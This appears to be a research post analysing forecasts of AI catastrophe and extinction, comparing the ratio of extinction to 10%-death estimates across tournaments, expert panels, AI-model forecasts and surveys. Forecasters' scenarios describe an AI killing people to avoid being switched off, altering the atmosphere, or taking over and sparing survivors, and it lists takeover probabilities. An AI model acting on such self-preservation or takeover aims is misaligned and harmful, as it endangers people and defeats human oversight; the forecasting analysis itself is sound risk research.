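Each team summarized its members' arguments, and Hadshar quotes from these summaries at length. The most common argument against extinction was that "it would be extremely difficult to kill everyone", as one team wrote. Another team thought that an AI system would have to make human extinction its explicit aim, because tracking down the last few thousand people would consume so many resources. Teams also pointed to human ingenuity and to how widely people have spread over the earth, with two million living in the Sahara alone.

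Several teams doubted that an AI system would have any reason to kill every human. One observed that nobody would expect it to exterminate raccoons, since they pose almost no threat to it, and thought the same was true of people who live tribal lives in remote parts of Papua New Guinea. To avoid being switched off, an AI system would need to stop only the people able to switch it off.

These arguments lower the ratio, since an AI system could kill a billion people in cities and armies without reaching remote places such as the Sahara. Many of the other arguments in the summaries lower both probabilities and so have less effect on the ratio. They include the claims that advanced AI will not arrive in time, that regulation will work, and that nobody will give AI systems control of nuclear weapons. One team argued that logistics would also make killing a tenth of humanity very hard.

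One team wrote that a single isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive the most extreme bioweapon. But the tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, and an isolated tribe can easily be smaller than that. Anyone who reasoned this way would have given too low a probability of extinction as the tournament defined it, which would make their ratio too low as well.

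More pessimistic forecasters described disasters that could kill everyone without anyone having to hunt down survivors. An AI system might reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet to suit its computers. Rival AI systems might wipe out humanity as a by-product of fighting each other. Some forecasters added that advanced AI could develop technologies that no one has thought of yet, which would undermine any estimate of the resources needed to reach remote places.

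The main disagreement about the ratio is thus over why people would die. If an AI system kills people because they are in its way, others may survive, and a catastrophe need not become an extinction. If it makes the planet uninhabitable, living in the Sahara would not protect anyone, and the ratio approaches 1.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, came to a similar view from the numbers. He compared the tournament with Metaculus, whose users were more worried about AI, and looked for the step in the argument that explained the difference. From the tournament's answers, he judged that the forecasters were about 80% confident of AGI by 2100, and he guessed that they would put the chance of superintelligence following from it at 50%. He thought these two steps could explain the tournament's lower estimate of catastrophe, even if its forecasters were no more optimistic about whether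 AI would share human aims, but could not explain its much lower estimate of extinction. He concluded that the forecasters must see a higher chance that AI kills many people but not everyone.

Alexander offers three ways this could happen. Humans might fight a war against AI and win. An AI system too limited to kill everyone might contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping terrorists build a bioweapon. Or AI might defeat humanity and let the survivors live.

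His calculation is rough, he admits to fudging parts of it, and he infers individual beliefs from group medians. But the written summaries support him. One team expected the world's armed forces to resist a hostile AI system, many forecasters mentioned pathogens, and the comparison with raccoons is a version of his third scenario.

### Why the ratio rises with the date

The superforecasters' ratio for AI rises from 0.01 for 2030 to 0.18 for 2100, and the experts' ratio rises from 0.06 to 0.25. The teams' arguments about remote populations do not explain this rise on their own, because places like the Sahara will stay just as remote over that period.

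One possible explanation is that extinction takes time, so the last survivors of a catastrophe may die only after the forecast's deadline. Suppose that a fixed fraction q of catastrophes end in extinction and that each takes L years to do so. Then, for any year T:

P(extinction by T) = q × P(catastrophe by T − L)

Dividing the equation for 2050 by the one for 2100 removes q. For the superforecasters, this gives:

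P(catastrophe by 2050 − L) ÷ P(catastrophe by 2100 − L) = 0.03 ÷ 0.38 = 0.08

The institute published medians for only three dates, so solving for L requires an assumption about the years in between. If the catastrophe probability rises in a straight line from one date to the next, L is about 17 years and q is 0.23. If it grows exponentially from 2030 to 2050 instead, L falls to about 7 years and q to 0.20. The same calculation for the AI experts gives a delay of only one to three years.

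Someone who imagines a long struggle against scattered survivors could conceivably expect a delay of 7 to 17 years. It is harder to believe that the two groups expect such different delays, and none of the rationales that Hadshar quotes mentions one. Delay should also make the ratio rise for non-anthropogenic risks such as asteroids and volcanoes, but that ratio falls from 0.15 to 0.09. This is weak evidence, however, because the probabilities are so small.

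Another explanation is that the kind of danger changes. In the near future, AI might help people to start a pandemic or a war, which most of humanity would survive. Later it might be able to defeat humanity by itself. On this view, the catastrophes that forecasters expect after 2050 should be deadlier than the earlier ones, and subtracting the medians gives a rough check:

| Period | Superforecasters' added catastrophe risk | Superforecasters' added extinction risk | Ratio | AI experts' ratio |
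|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 to 2050 | 0.72 points | 0.03 points | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| 2050 to 2100 | 1.40 points | 0.35 points | 0.25 | 0.27 |

For the second half of the century, the superforecasters' ratio of 0.25 is almost the same as the experts' 0.27. The two groups differ mainly in the years before 2050. This would make sense if they had similar ideas about what very capable AI could do but the superforecasters expected it later. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that AGI would exist by 2030, as judged by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, while the experts gave 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

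The mix of disasters would not have to change very much. If the less deadly AI catastrophes have the superforecasters' ratio for engineered pathogens, 0.013, and attempted takeovers have the ratio of 0.9 assumed earlier, takeovers would need to make up about 3% of the AI catastrophes expected by 2050 and 19% of those expected by 2100.

The ratio for nuclear war is evidence against this explanation. It rises by a factor of 3.4 between 2050 and 2100, not far short of the 4.3 for AI, although nuclear weapons can already destroy cities and will not gain the ability to track down survivors. Some forecasters may have expected larger arsenals, or thought that AI would make nuclear war deadlier. But much of the rise for AI may come from something that affects the forecasts for both causes, such as delay or the way people handle very small numbers.

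Forecasters may treat the extinction question as absurd for a near date and write down the smallest number that seems respectable, then think about it properly for later dates. The ratio would then rise because their method had changed. This could well explain the 2030 forecasts, where the superforecasters' median for extinction is one in a million. It is less convincing for the experts' 2050 forecasts, where the median for extinction is 1.1%, an ordinary small probability.

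The reading material may also have raised the extinction estimates for later dates. According to a comment under Hadshar's account, participants received a list of seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%. If those figures concerned outcomes late in the century, they would have raised the estimates for 2100 more than those for 2030. The experts' median of 3% may partly reflect this influence, but the superforecasters' 0.38% is less than a tenth of the most common figure on the list.

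The published medians are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Each person's answers for all three dates would help, because the rise should appear in the individual answers of a forecaster who believed the danger was changing. If it appeared only in the group medians, it would probably result from which forecasters happened to be in the middle for each date.

### The follow-up survey on AGI

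If forecasters expect extinction mainly from very capable AI, telling them to assume such AI should raise their extinction estimate sharply. In its survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070, meaning cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour or transform the world just as deeply. It also asked about "transformative AI", which it defined by a year in which world output exceeds the previous annual peak by more than 15%.

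| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21 to 23) |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The assumption of AGI appears to multiply the superforecasters' estimate by more than four and the experts' by three. Hadshar reads the results this way, but the two questions also differ in other ways. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, with a threshold of 5,000 people. In the follow-up, participants gave "the probability of human extinction", and the wording Hadshar quotes includes neither a cause nor a threshold.

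The tournament's medians for extinction from all causes by 2100 were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, the same figures that the follow-up produced for AGI. If respondents took the new question to cover every cause, assuming AGI may have changed their estimates very little. The match could be a coincidence, since somewhat different people answered, and a survey about AI may have made the intended cause obvious. Even so, the fourfold increase is not secure evidence that superforecasters' doubts about extinction stem from doubts about AGI.

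The follow-up's published results don't include a probability of a 10% catastrophe under the same assumption of AGI, so readers can't tell whether the forecasters think AGI would make catastrophes deadlier or only more likely. If assuming AGI multiplied both the probability of extinction and that of a 10% catastrophe by four, the ratio between them would stay the same.

Extending the date from 2100 to 2200 tripled the superforecasters' estimate but raised the experts' only from 6% to 7%. Superforecasters appear to place most of the extinction risk that follows AGI between 2100 and 2200, which again suggests that much of the two groups' disagreement is about timing.

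### The forecasters with the best reciprocal scores

Since no one can yet check the forecasts for 2050 and 2100, the institute looked separately at the fifth of each group who had best predicted other people's answers. Their ratios are quite different:

| Top fifth by reciprocal score | Measure | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (16) | 10% catastrophe | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% |
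| Superforecasters (16) | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| Superforecasters (16) | Ratio | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| AI experts (5) | 10% catastrophe | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |
| AI experts (5) | Extinction | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |
| AI experts (5) | Ratio | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

For 2100, the top superforecasters' median for catastrophe was 1.82%, slightly below the 2.13% for superforecasters as a whole. Their extinction median was less than a quarter of the full group's, so their ratio of extinction to catastrophe was 0.05, compared with 0.18 for the full group. The top experts' medians were both far below those of experts as a whole, but the difference was proportionally larger for extinction, so their ratio was 0.08, compared with 0.25 for all experts.

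The ratios also no longer rise steadily with the date. The top superforecasters' ratio drops from 0.10 to 0.004 and then recovers to 0.05, while the top experts' ratio rises and then halves. No plausible theory of AI danger implies that catastrophes by 2050 would be 25 times less likely to end in extinction than catastrophes by 2030. These swings are almost certainly due to tiny estimates and tiny groups, since the median of five people is a single person's answer.

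It is also unclear whether forecasters with good reciprocal scores deserve extra trust. Hadshar mentions evidence that these scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the correlation holds for forecasts out to 2100. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, many of whom have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups predicted experts' forecasts about equally well.

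Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. That would lower their reciprocal scores and keep many of them out of the top fifth, even if they were right about AI. Because the top fifth has fewer worried people, its lower ratio is not independent evidence that an AI catastrophe would leave survivors.

### What individual answers would add

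The institute has put the raw forecasts online, so a researcher could compute each participant's own ratio, the median and spread of those ratios, and the share of people who thought extinction more likely than a catastrophe. The published medians show only that, if the same 88 superforecasters answered both questions, at least one had a ratio of 0.18 or lower for 2100 and at least one had a ratio of 0.18 or higher. This is because if everyone's extinction estimate were more than 0.18 times their catastrophe estimate, the same would be true of the medians.

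Some of the answers appear to have been incoherent. A participant quoted in the comments under Hadshar's account recalled people who thought an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because the later period includes the earlier one. The participant also remembered someone predicting that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live, and did not know whether the organisers had removed such answers. People who make mistakes with dates may also rate extinction as more likely than 10% mortality, even though extinction would involve at least that many deaths. A few careless answers hardly change a median, but they could produce extreme individual ratios, so anyone analysing the raw data would need to report how many there were.

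Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, a reader calculated that the 95% confidence interval around the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 has an upper end about twice its lower end. If the published median of 1% is near the middle of that interval, sampling error alone could move the all-cause ratio of 0.11 to anywhere between roughly 0.08 and 0.16. The interval describes only how the median might change with a different sample of superforecasters, not how unsure each forecaster was or how far all of them might be from the truth.

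### The accuracy results of 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute published its first check of the tournament's forecasts against events in September 2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute now counts 172 questions in the tournament, apparently because it treats each date as a separate question.

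Both groups underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. Across the Olympiad and three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

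The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as renewable energy and bioweapons, so the wider results do not support giving more trust to the experts' higher estimates of AI risk or their higher ratios. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change.

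The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each person's short-range accuracy with their long-range estimates of risk and found correlations close to zero. It did not report whether accurate forecasters had higher or lower ratios of extinction to catastrophe estimates.

The results give some support to combining forecasts by taking the median, which was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. This is a reason to take the median probability of a catastrophe more seriously than one person's estimate, but it does not apply to the ratio of two medians. A fair test of that ratio would need a group's forecasts for two nested events, such as a small and a large epidemic, and many cases in which the smaller event had happened.

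The surprise about AI progress may affect the ratios indirectly. If the superforecasters' ratio rises after 2050 because they expected dangerous AI to arrive late, faster progress should bring their 2050 ratio closer to their 2100 ratio. If the rise comes from delay, or from how people handle tiny numbers, faster progress doesn't give them that reason to raise the 2050 ratio. Asking the same forecasters both questions again would help distinguish these explanations.

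More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether AI has caused a 10% catastrophe by then. Nearly all the participants expected that it would not. If they are right, the outcome will provide no evidence about the ratio, which concerns only what happens if a catastrophe occurs.

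## Later panels, surveys and forecasting platforms

The gravest outcome in the published summary of the newest large survey of AI risk is AI killing a tenth of humanity, so the summary gives no ratio between extinction and lesser catastrophe estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026 as the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year project to collect probabilities from leading AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

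The table gives the experts' median answers. The figures that assume no particular speed of AI progress come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| 10% catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| From AI, given slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| From AI, given rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| From any cause | – | 4.2% | 10% |

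AI experts in the 2022 tournament were more pessimistic, giving a catastrophe from AI a 5% chance by 2050 and a 12% chance by 2100. The panel is a different group, so its lower figures don't necessarily mean that anyone has become less worried.

Readers can easily mistake these numbers for estimates of extinction. For example, Insider.gr published a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on whether AI will kill us all. The article's answer is "probably not", but it then cites the panel's question about the death of 10% of humanity as the best available attempt at a forecast.

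The wave does allow comparisons between causes, such as AI's share of the total risk given rapid progress. That share is about two-thirds, whether calculated as the ratio of medians or as the median of respondents' own ratios. To calculate the median of respondents' ratios, the institute had to match each person's answers across questions. If it asked the panel about extinction, it could match those answers too and publish the median of the within-forecaster ratios.

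The experts' median is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. Respondents explained that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. That could make catastrophes more frequent, deadlier or both, and separating the two effects would require an extinction estimate under each scenario.

### From fifty deaths to a tenth of humanity

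Only two endpoints in the wave share a cause and a date, and both fall short of extinction. One is an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. The other is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median probability for this smaller event was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The endpoints are nested, because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity also kills 50 people. The experts' median for the larger catastrophe was 2%, so the ratio of their medians is 2% ÷ 62%, or 0.03.

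The experts also gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it happens, will come by 2031. A quarter of 62% is 15.5%, and the ratio of their 0.3% for a catastrophe by 2030 to this figure is about 0.02. The comparison is rough because the dates are a year apart, but the ratio seems to change little between 2030 and 2050. Over the same period, the tournament experts' ratio of extinction to catastrophe almost quadrupled.

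A catastrophe that killed 10% of people would cause nearly 17 million times as many deaths as an event that killed 50. If a power law connects the probabilities of the two events, a ratio of 0.03 between them implies an exponent of about 0.21, half the exponent for wars. Extending the same law to extinction gives an extinction-to-catastrophe ratio of 0.62. The tournament's ratios for 2050 were lower, at 0.22 for experts and 0.04 for superforecasters.

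The extrapolation fails partly because small and large AI disasters would be different kinds of event. When forecasters described how AI might kill 50 people or cost $100 billion, they most often mentioned cyberattacks and faults in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Few power-grid failures could escalate enough to kill a billion people. The probability of such failures is therefore little help in estimating whether an AI system that had already killed a tenth of humanity would kill everyone.

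A small disaster could also make a large one less likely. Some respondents expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe could reach the 10% threshold. A forecaster who believes this will have a low ratio between the panel's two endpoints, but may still have a high ratio of extinction to catastrophe if they think a catastrophe that overcame those protections would probably kill everyone.

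### Forecasts made by AI systems

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which collects forecasts from AI systems instead of people. The four models at launch were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) reports that each model runs its own web searches and submits probabilities with a short rationale every week.

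The scale of losses runs from a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to a tenth of humanity, as Harford describes it. For the top step, the medians of the four models on 10 September were:

| 10% catastrophe | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From AI | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| From any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| AI's share | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

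The models' median for an AI catastrophe is three times that of the panel's experts for 2050 and about two and a half times for 2100. AI also makes up a larger share of the total danger in the models' forecasts than in the experts' medians, where it is about half for both dates.

One of the lower steps is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage from AI-related incidents. Any AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would also pass this step, so the ratio of the top step's probability to this one's can't exceed 1. The ratio must be at least 0.06 by 2050 and 0.12 by 2100, because the lower step's probability can't exceed 100%. This wide range still excludes a ratio as low as the 0.03 between the panel's two endpoints. Much of the difference comes from the models' higher estimate for the top step.

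A ratio between two AIRO steps mixes deaths with other harms. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that its forecasts for the lower steps are "not forecasts of deaths alone", because economic damage or illness can also meet their thresholds. The top step counts only deaths. A model that forecasts many expensive cyberattacks that kill nobody will therefore have a low ratio, even if it predicts that most deadly AI incidents would become catastrophes.

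Each AI model answered every question, and the institute reports each model's forecasts separately, so readers can calculate ratios within a single forecaster. The tournament's published medians did not allow this. The institute also points out that models can answer questions about many thresholds and dates without getting tired. A person may become careless after estimating the risk at 20 levels of severity.

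The ensemble median is less useful for this purpose because, if different models are in the middle at different steps, dividing one median by another combines different forecasters, just as it does with people. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, the four estimates run from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The median of 6% is the average of the middle two estimates, so both must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%, which leaves Opus 5 far below the rest.

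Small losses are also frequent enough to check, and Harford suggests that they might help us understand larger risks. If AI incidents that kill a thousand people become common, the institute could count how many go on to kill ten thousand and compare that share with the models' ratio. A close match would be evidence that the models can predict how incidents grow, but weak evidence about extinction, for the same reason that infrastructure failures are.

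AI systems have become good at ordinary forecasting questions, but a ratio of nested probabilities is a conditional probability, which they may estimate less well. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the institute had found AI forecasters significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts there thought the models had improved since then but were still behind the best human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) also notes that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability. Its author works with a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate their faults.

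A stable ratio could be a sign of shallow reasoning. When Scott Alexander asked the institute's experts about telling a model to adopt the view that AI will advance very fast, they replied that this does not work, because the model just gives higher estimates for every question about AI without working out what the view implies. Raising every estimate by the same factor leaves all the ratios unchanged. An analyst might then conclude that the models agree about how deadly AI catastrophes are, even though their estimates involved no reasoning about that question.

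In the AIRO study, each model forecast how capable the best AI would be in six months, as measured by a combined benchmark score, and then assumed a result at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. This assumption raised the estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42. It is worth checking whether the estimate for the 10% catastrophe rose more than the estimates for smaller harms, as it should if faster progress also makes catastrophes deadlier. An equal rise would suggest that the models had only made a general upward adjustment to their risk estimates.

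The models' forecasts are not independent either, because two companies trained all four and the models' web searches can turn up the tournament's and the panel's results. A model that reproduces a human ratio may have taken it from those results. The ensemble's ratios may also be unstable. On 23 September, 13 days after the published forecasts, Harford reported a less than 5% chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050, with the risk from any cause still at 8.5%. If the ensemble's forecast really had changed, AI's share of the risk had fallen from 0.71 to less than 0.59.

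### How much money counts as a catastrophe?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses "catastrophe" for events that can be far smaller than the death of a tenth of humanity. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed experts from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025, according to IDM. The experts answered anonymously, saw their peers' reasoning, and could revise their answers. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030.

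Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* reports that the experts gave the highest probability, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, followed by 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for concentration of power. The panel's experts gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The two groups would disagree by a factor of about 70 if they were estimating the same thing.

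Most of that gap comes from the MIT study's lower threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A 10% catastrophe would kill about 830 times that many people. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert in the institute's panel expected Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031, and gave a one-in-four chance that the figure would reach $93 billion. Ordinary fraud in one country could therefore come close to the MIT study's financial threshold in a single year, although the threshold was presumably meant for more dramatic events.

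The panel's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion is a better match for the MIT study. The panel's experts gave such an event about a 15.5% chance by 2031, while the MIT experts gave their leading risk alone 21.5% by 2030. These estimates still differ, but by far less than a factor of 70. The MIT study also counts intangible harm, such as lasting damage to democracy, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

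Three of these sources treat lives and money as alternatives, at very different rates:

| Source | Deaths | Or damage | Implied damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AIRO step | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 1,000,000 | $100 billion | $100,000 |

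A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count for the panel and the MIT study but not for the AIRO step. A disease that killed 300,000 people and did $50 billion of damage would count for the panel and AIRO but would fall below the MIT study's thresholds for deaths and money. The MIT and AIRO endpoints therefore overlap, but neither contains the other, even though the MIT study's threshold of a million deaths sounds more severe. Dividing an answer to one by an answer to the other would therefore not give a conditional probability.

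In the MIT study, each expert spread probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. An analyst could work out how likely an expert thought a harm was to be catastrophic, given that it was at least moderate. But the highest level includes everything from a $100 billion loss to extinction, so the analyst could not separate the expert's estimate for extinction from the estimate for lesser catastrophes.

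The right ratio would also depend heavily on the risk. Even with practical safeguards, the experts gave an 11% chance of catastrophic harm from inequality and unemployment and a 12% chance from environmental damage caused by AI. Mass unemployment could easily cost $100 billion, but it would be very unlikely to kill everyone. The share of catastrophes that end in extinction would presumably be much larger for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

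IDM's account of the study also mentions an estimate of "near 3 per cent" for human extinction from AI, which comes from the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. This estimate can't be compared directly with the MIT experts' 21.5%, because it comes from different experts, covers 78 years rather than about five, and is for extinction rather than events that may kill nobody. Despite these differences, dividing the 3% by the 21.5% gives 0.14, which looks like a plausible extinction ratio and is almost the midpoint between the tournament's two ratios for 2050.

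### When the endpoint and the date change together

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 adversarial collaboration that asked the same people about a more severe and a less severe set of outcomes, but over very different periods. For eight weeks in April and May, 11 sceptics of AI risk and 11 people worried about it read background material and argued with one another. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried group consisted of experts suggested by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

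The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%. Both figures include extinction and any collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Hundreds of thousands of people could survive such a collapse. The medians are therefore upper limits on the groups' estimates of extinction as the tournament defined it, except for the rare case in which the population fell below 5,000 and then recovered.

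The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a broader set of harms over a thousand years. These included extinction through AI, misaligned AI causing the human population to fall by half, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. Almost every existential catastrophe would also belong to this set, so the endpoints are nearly nested.

Dividing the first answer by the second mixes severity with timing, which can be written as two separate ratios:

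P(existential by 2100) ÷ P(harm in 1,000 years) = severity × timing

Severity is P(existential by 2100) ÷ P(harm by 2100), which is the ratio we want. Timing is P(harm by 2100) ÷ P(harm in 1,000 years). The published medians do not include the probability of the broader harms by 2100, so we cannot separate severity from timing using those medians alone.

The worried group's missing number must be between 20% and 40%. It is at least 20% because the broader harms by 2100 include existential catastrophes by 2100, and at most 40% because that is the figure for the full thousand years. The severity ratio for someone with the group's median answers is therefore between 0.5 and 1, which means this person thinks at least half of the serious AI harms this century would be existential catastrophes.

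The sceptics' missing estimate for harm before 2100 could be anywhere from 0.12% to 30%, which would put the severity ratio between 0.004 and 1. If they spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, and the ratio would be 0.05. An even spread probably puts too much of the danger in this century, because the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that shapes the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. If only 0.5 percentage points of the 30% fell before 2100, the sceptics' ratio would be 0.24.

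Timing does not explain all of the disagreement, however. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups disagreed about whether killing every living human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI system. Because the ratio depends on how easily AI could kill the last survivors, a ratio from one group will give the wrong answer for the other, even when the dates match.

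### A billion deaths and extinction

Two older sources pair questions with the same cause and deadline. One is a 2008 Oxford survey, cited by Hadshar, in which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked how likely superintelligent AI was to kill a billion people by 2100 and how likely it was to cause human extinction by then. The median was 5% for both, so the ratio of medians is 1. A billion people were about 15% of humanity at the time, so the lesser outcome is only slightly worse than a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity.

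Taken literally, a ratio of 1 means that any superintelligent AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone, as in the two-peaked model. This position is coherent and fits the question's mention of superintelligence. The tournament asked about AI in general, so its forecasters could include war, terrorism and accidents with weaker systems, all of which would leave more survivors.

But the medians could be equal even if few respondents thought extinction was as likely as a billion deaths. For example, if three people gave probabilities of 5%, 5% and 20% for a billion deaths and, in the same order, 1%, 5% and 5% for extinction, both medians would be 5%, but the individual ratios would be 0.2, 1 and 0.25. If the same people answered both questions, equal medians imply only that at least one of them gave extinction a probability at least as high as that of a billion deaths.

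Rounding adds more uncertainty. People often use 5% to mean a small but serious chance. If respondents round to the nearest five percentage points, 5% can mean anything from 2.5% to 7.5%, so two answers of 5% can come from estimates with a ratio as low as one third. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that respondents saw no large difference between the two outcomes than that they saw no difference at all.

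Metaculus, where anyone can submit forecasts, had two questions with more precise thresholds. Hadshar reports Metaculus forecasts of 3.99% for an AI failure that reduces the human population by more than 10% by 2100, and 1.9% for one that reduces it by more than 95%, a ratio of 0.48. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so the two figures may come from different groups of people.

The more severe question still falls short of extinction, so the extinction ratio depends on how hard it would be to kill the remaining 5% of people. A power law fitted to the two Metaculus figures, with the hard cutoff described earlier, gives a ratio of extinction to 10% catastrophe of 0.47. With the soft cutoff, where some people are far harder to kill than others, the same two figures give a ratio about a fifth as large, 0.09, because the probability of leaving fewer than 5,000 survivors drops to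 0.37%.

These figures predate the tournament report and should not be treated as what Metaculus users believe now. The platform has a newer question on extinction itself, which is whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI. But comparing those forecasts with forecasts of a tenth of humanity dying by 2100 would mix the effect of severity with expectations about when AGI will arrive. A usable pair of questions would cover both outcomes five years after AGI and record the answers of people who forecast both.

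### One question for two outcomes

In November 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published a survey asking 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries for the chance of "mänsklighetens undergång", the end of humanity. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* quotes the definition: advanced AI causes human extinction before 2050, or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. The most pessimistic answers, from 60% to 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology. Others thought the risk was low, and a third group said too little is known to give an estimate.

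As with the bundled question in the AI Impacts surveys, nobody can tell from such an answer how much of the probability is for extinction. Extinction might account for 65 percentage points of a professor's 70%, or for only 5.

Dividing the answer by the same person's estimate for a 10% catastrophe would not give the ratio of extinction to catastrophe, because the two outcomes only partly overlap. AI systems might take permanent control without killing anyone, which would count for Svenska Dagbladet but not as a 10% catastrophe. A professor who gives 5% to extinction and 65% to loss of control with survivors would answer 70% to Svenska Dagbladet, but could give a 10% catastrophe a 20% chance. Dividing 70% by 20% gives 3.5, although the professor's actual ratio of extinction to catastrophe is 0.25.

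Rosenberg and colleagues worded their thousand-year harms so that no two could happen together, which lets an analyst add or compare their probabilities. With one more question, Svenska Dagbladet could have asked separately about extinction and loss of control with survivors, then added the two probabilities to get its headline figure.

The table shows which ratios can be calculated from each source. The ratios for the 2023 collaboration are the limits on severity after adjusting for the difference in dates.

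| Source | Date of forecasts | Graver endpoint ÷ lesser endpoint | Same people answered both? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, in Hadshar | 2008 | Extinction ÷ a billion deaths, by 2100 | Same survey | 1 |
| Metaculus, in Hadshar | By 2023 | More than 95% dead ÷ more than 10% dead, by 2100 | Not necessarily | 0.48 |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, worried group | 2023 | Existential catastrophe ÷ broader harms, by 2100 | Yes, but for different periods | 0.5 to 1 |
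| Rosenberg and colleagues, sceptics | 2023 | Existential catastrophe ÷ broader harms, by 2100 | Yes, but for different periods | 0.004 to 1 |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Late 2025 | No endpoint above a million deaths or $100 billion | – | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | May–June 2026 | 10% catastrophe ÷ 50 deaths or $100 billion, by 2050 | Same panel | 0.03 |
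| Forecasting Research Institute, AIRO | September 2026 | 10% catastrophe ÷ 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, by 2050 | Yes, four AI models | 0.06 to 1 |
| Svenska Dagbladet, in Omni | November 2026 | Extinction and loss of control in one question | – | None |

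## Individual researchers' breakdowns of takeover, mass death and extinction

In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published his probabilities for several bad outcomes from AI. He gave them all at the same time, so the ratios between them compare one forecaster's views at a single point.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Takeover by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
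| Takeover by AI systems that other AI systems build later | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
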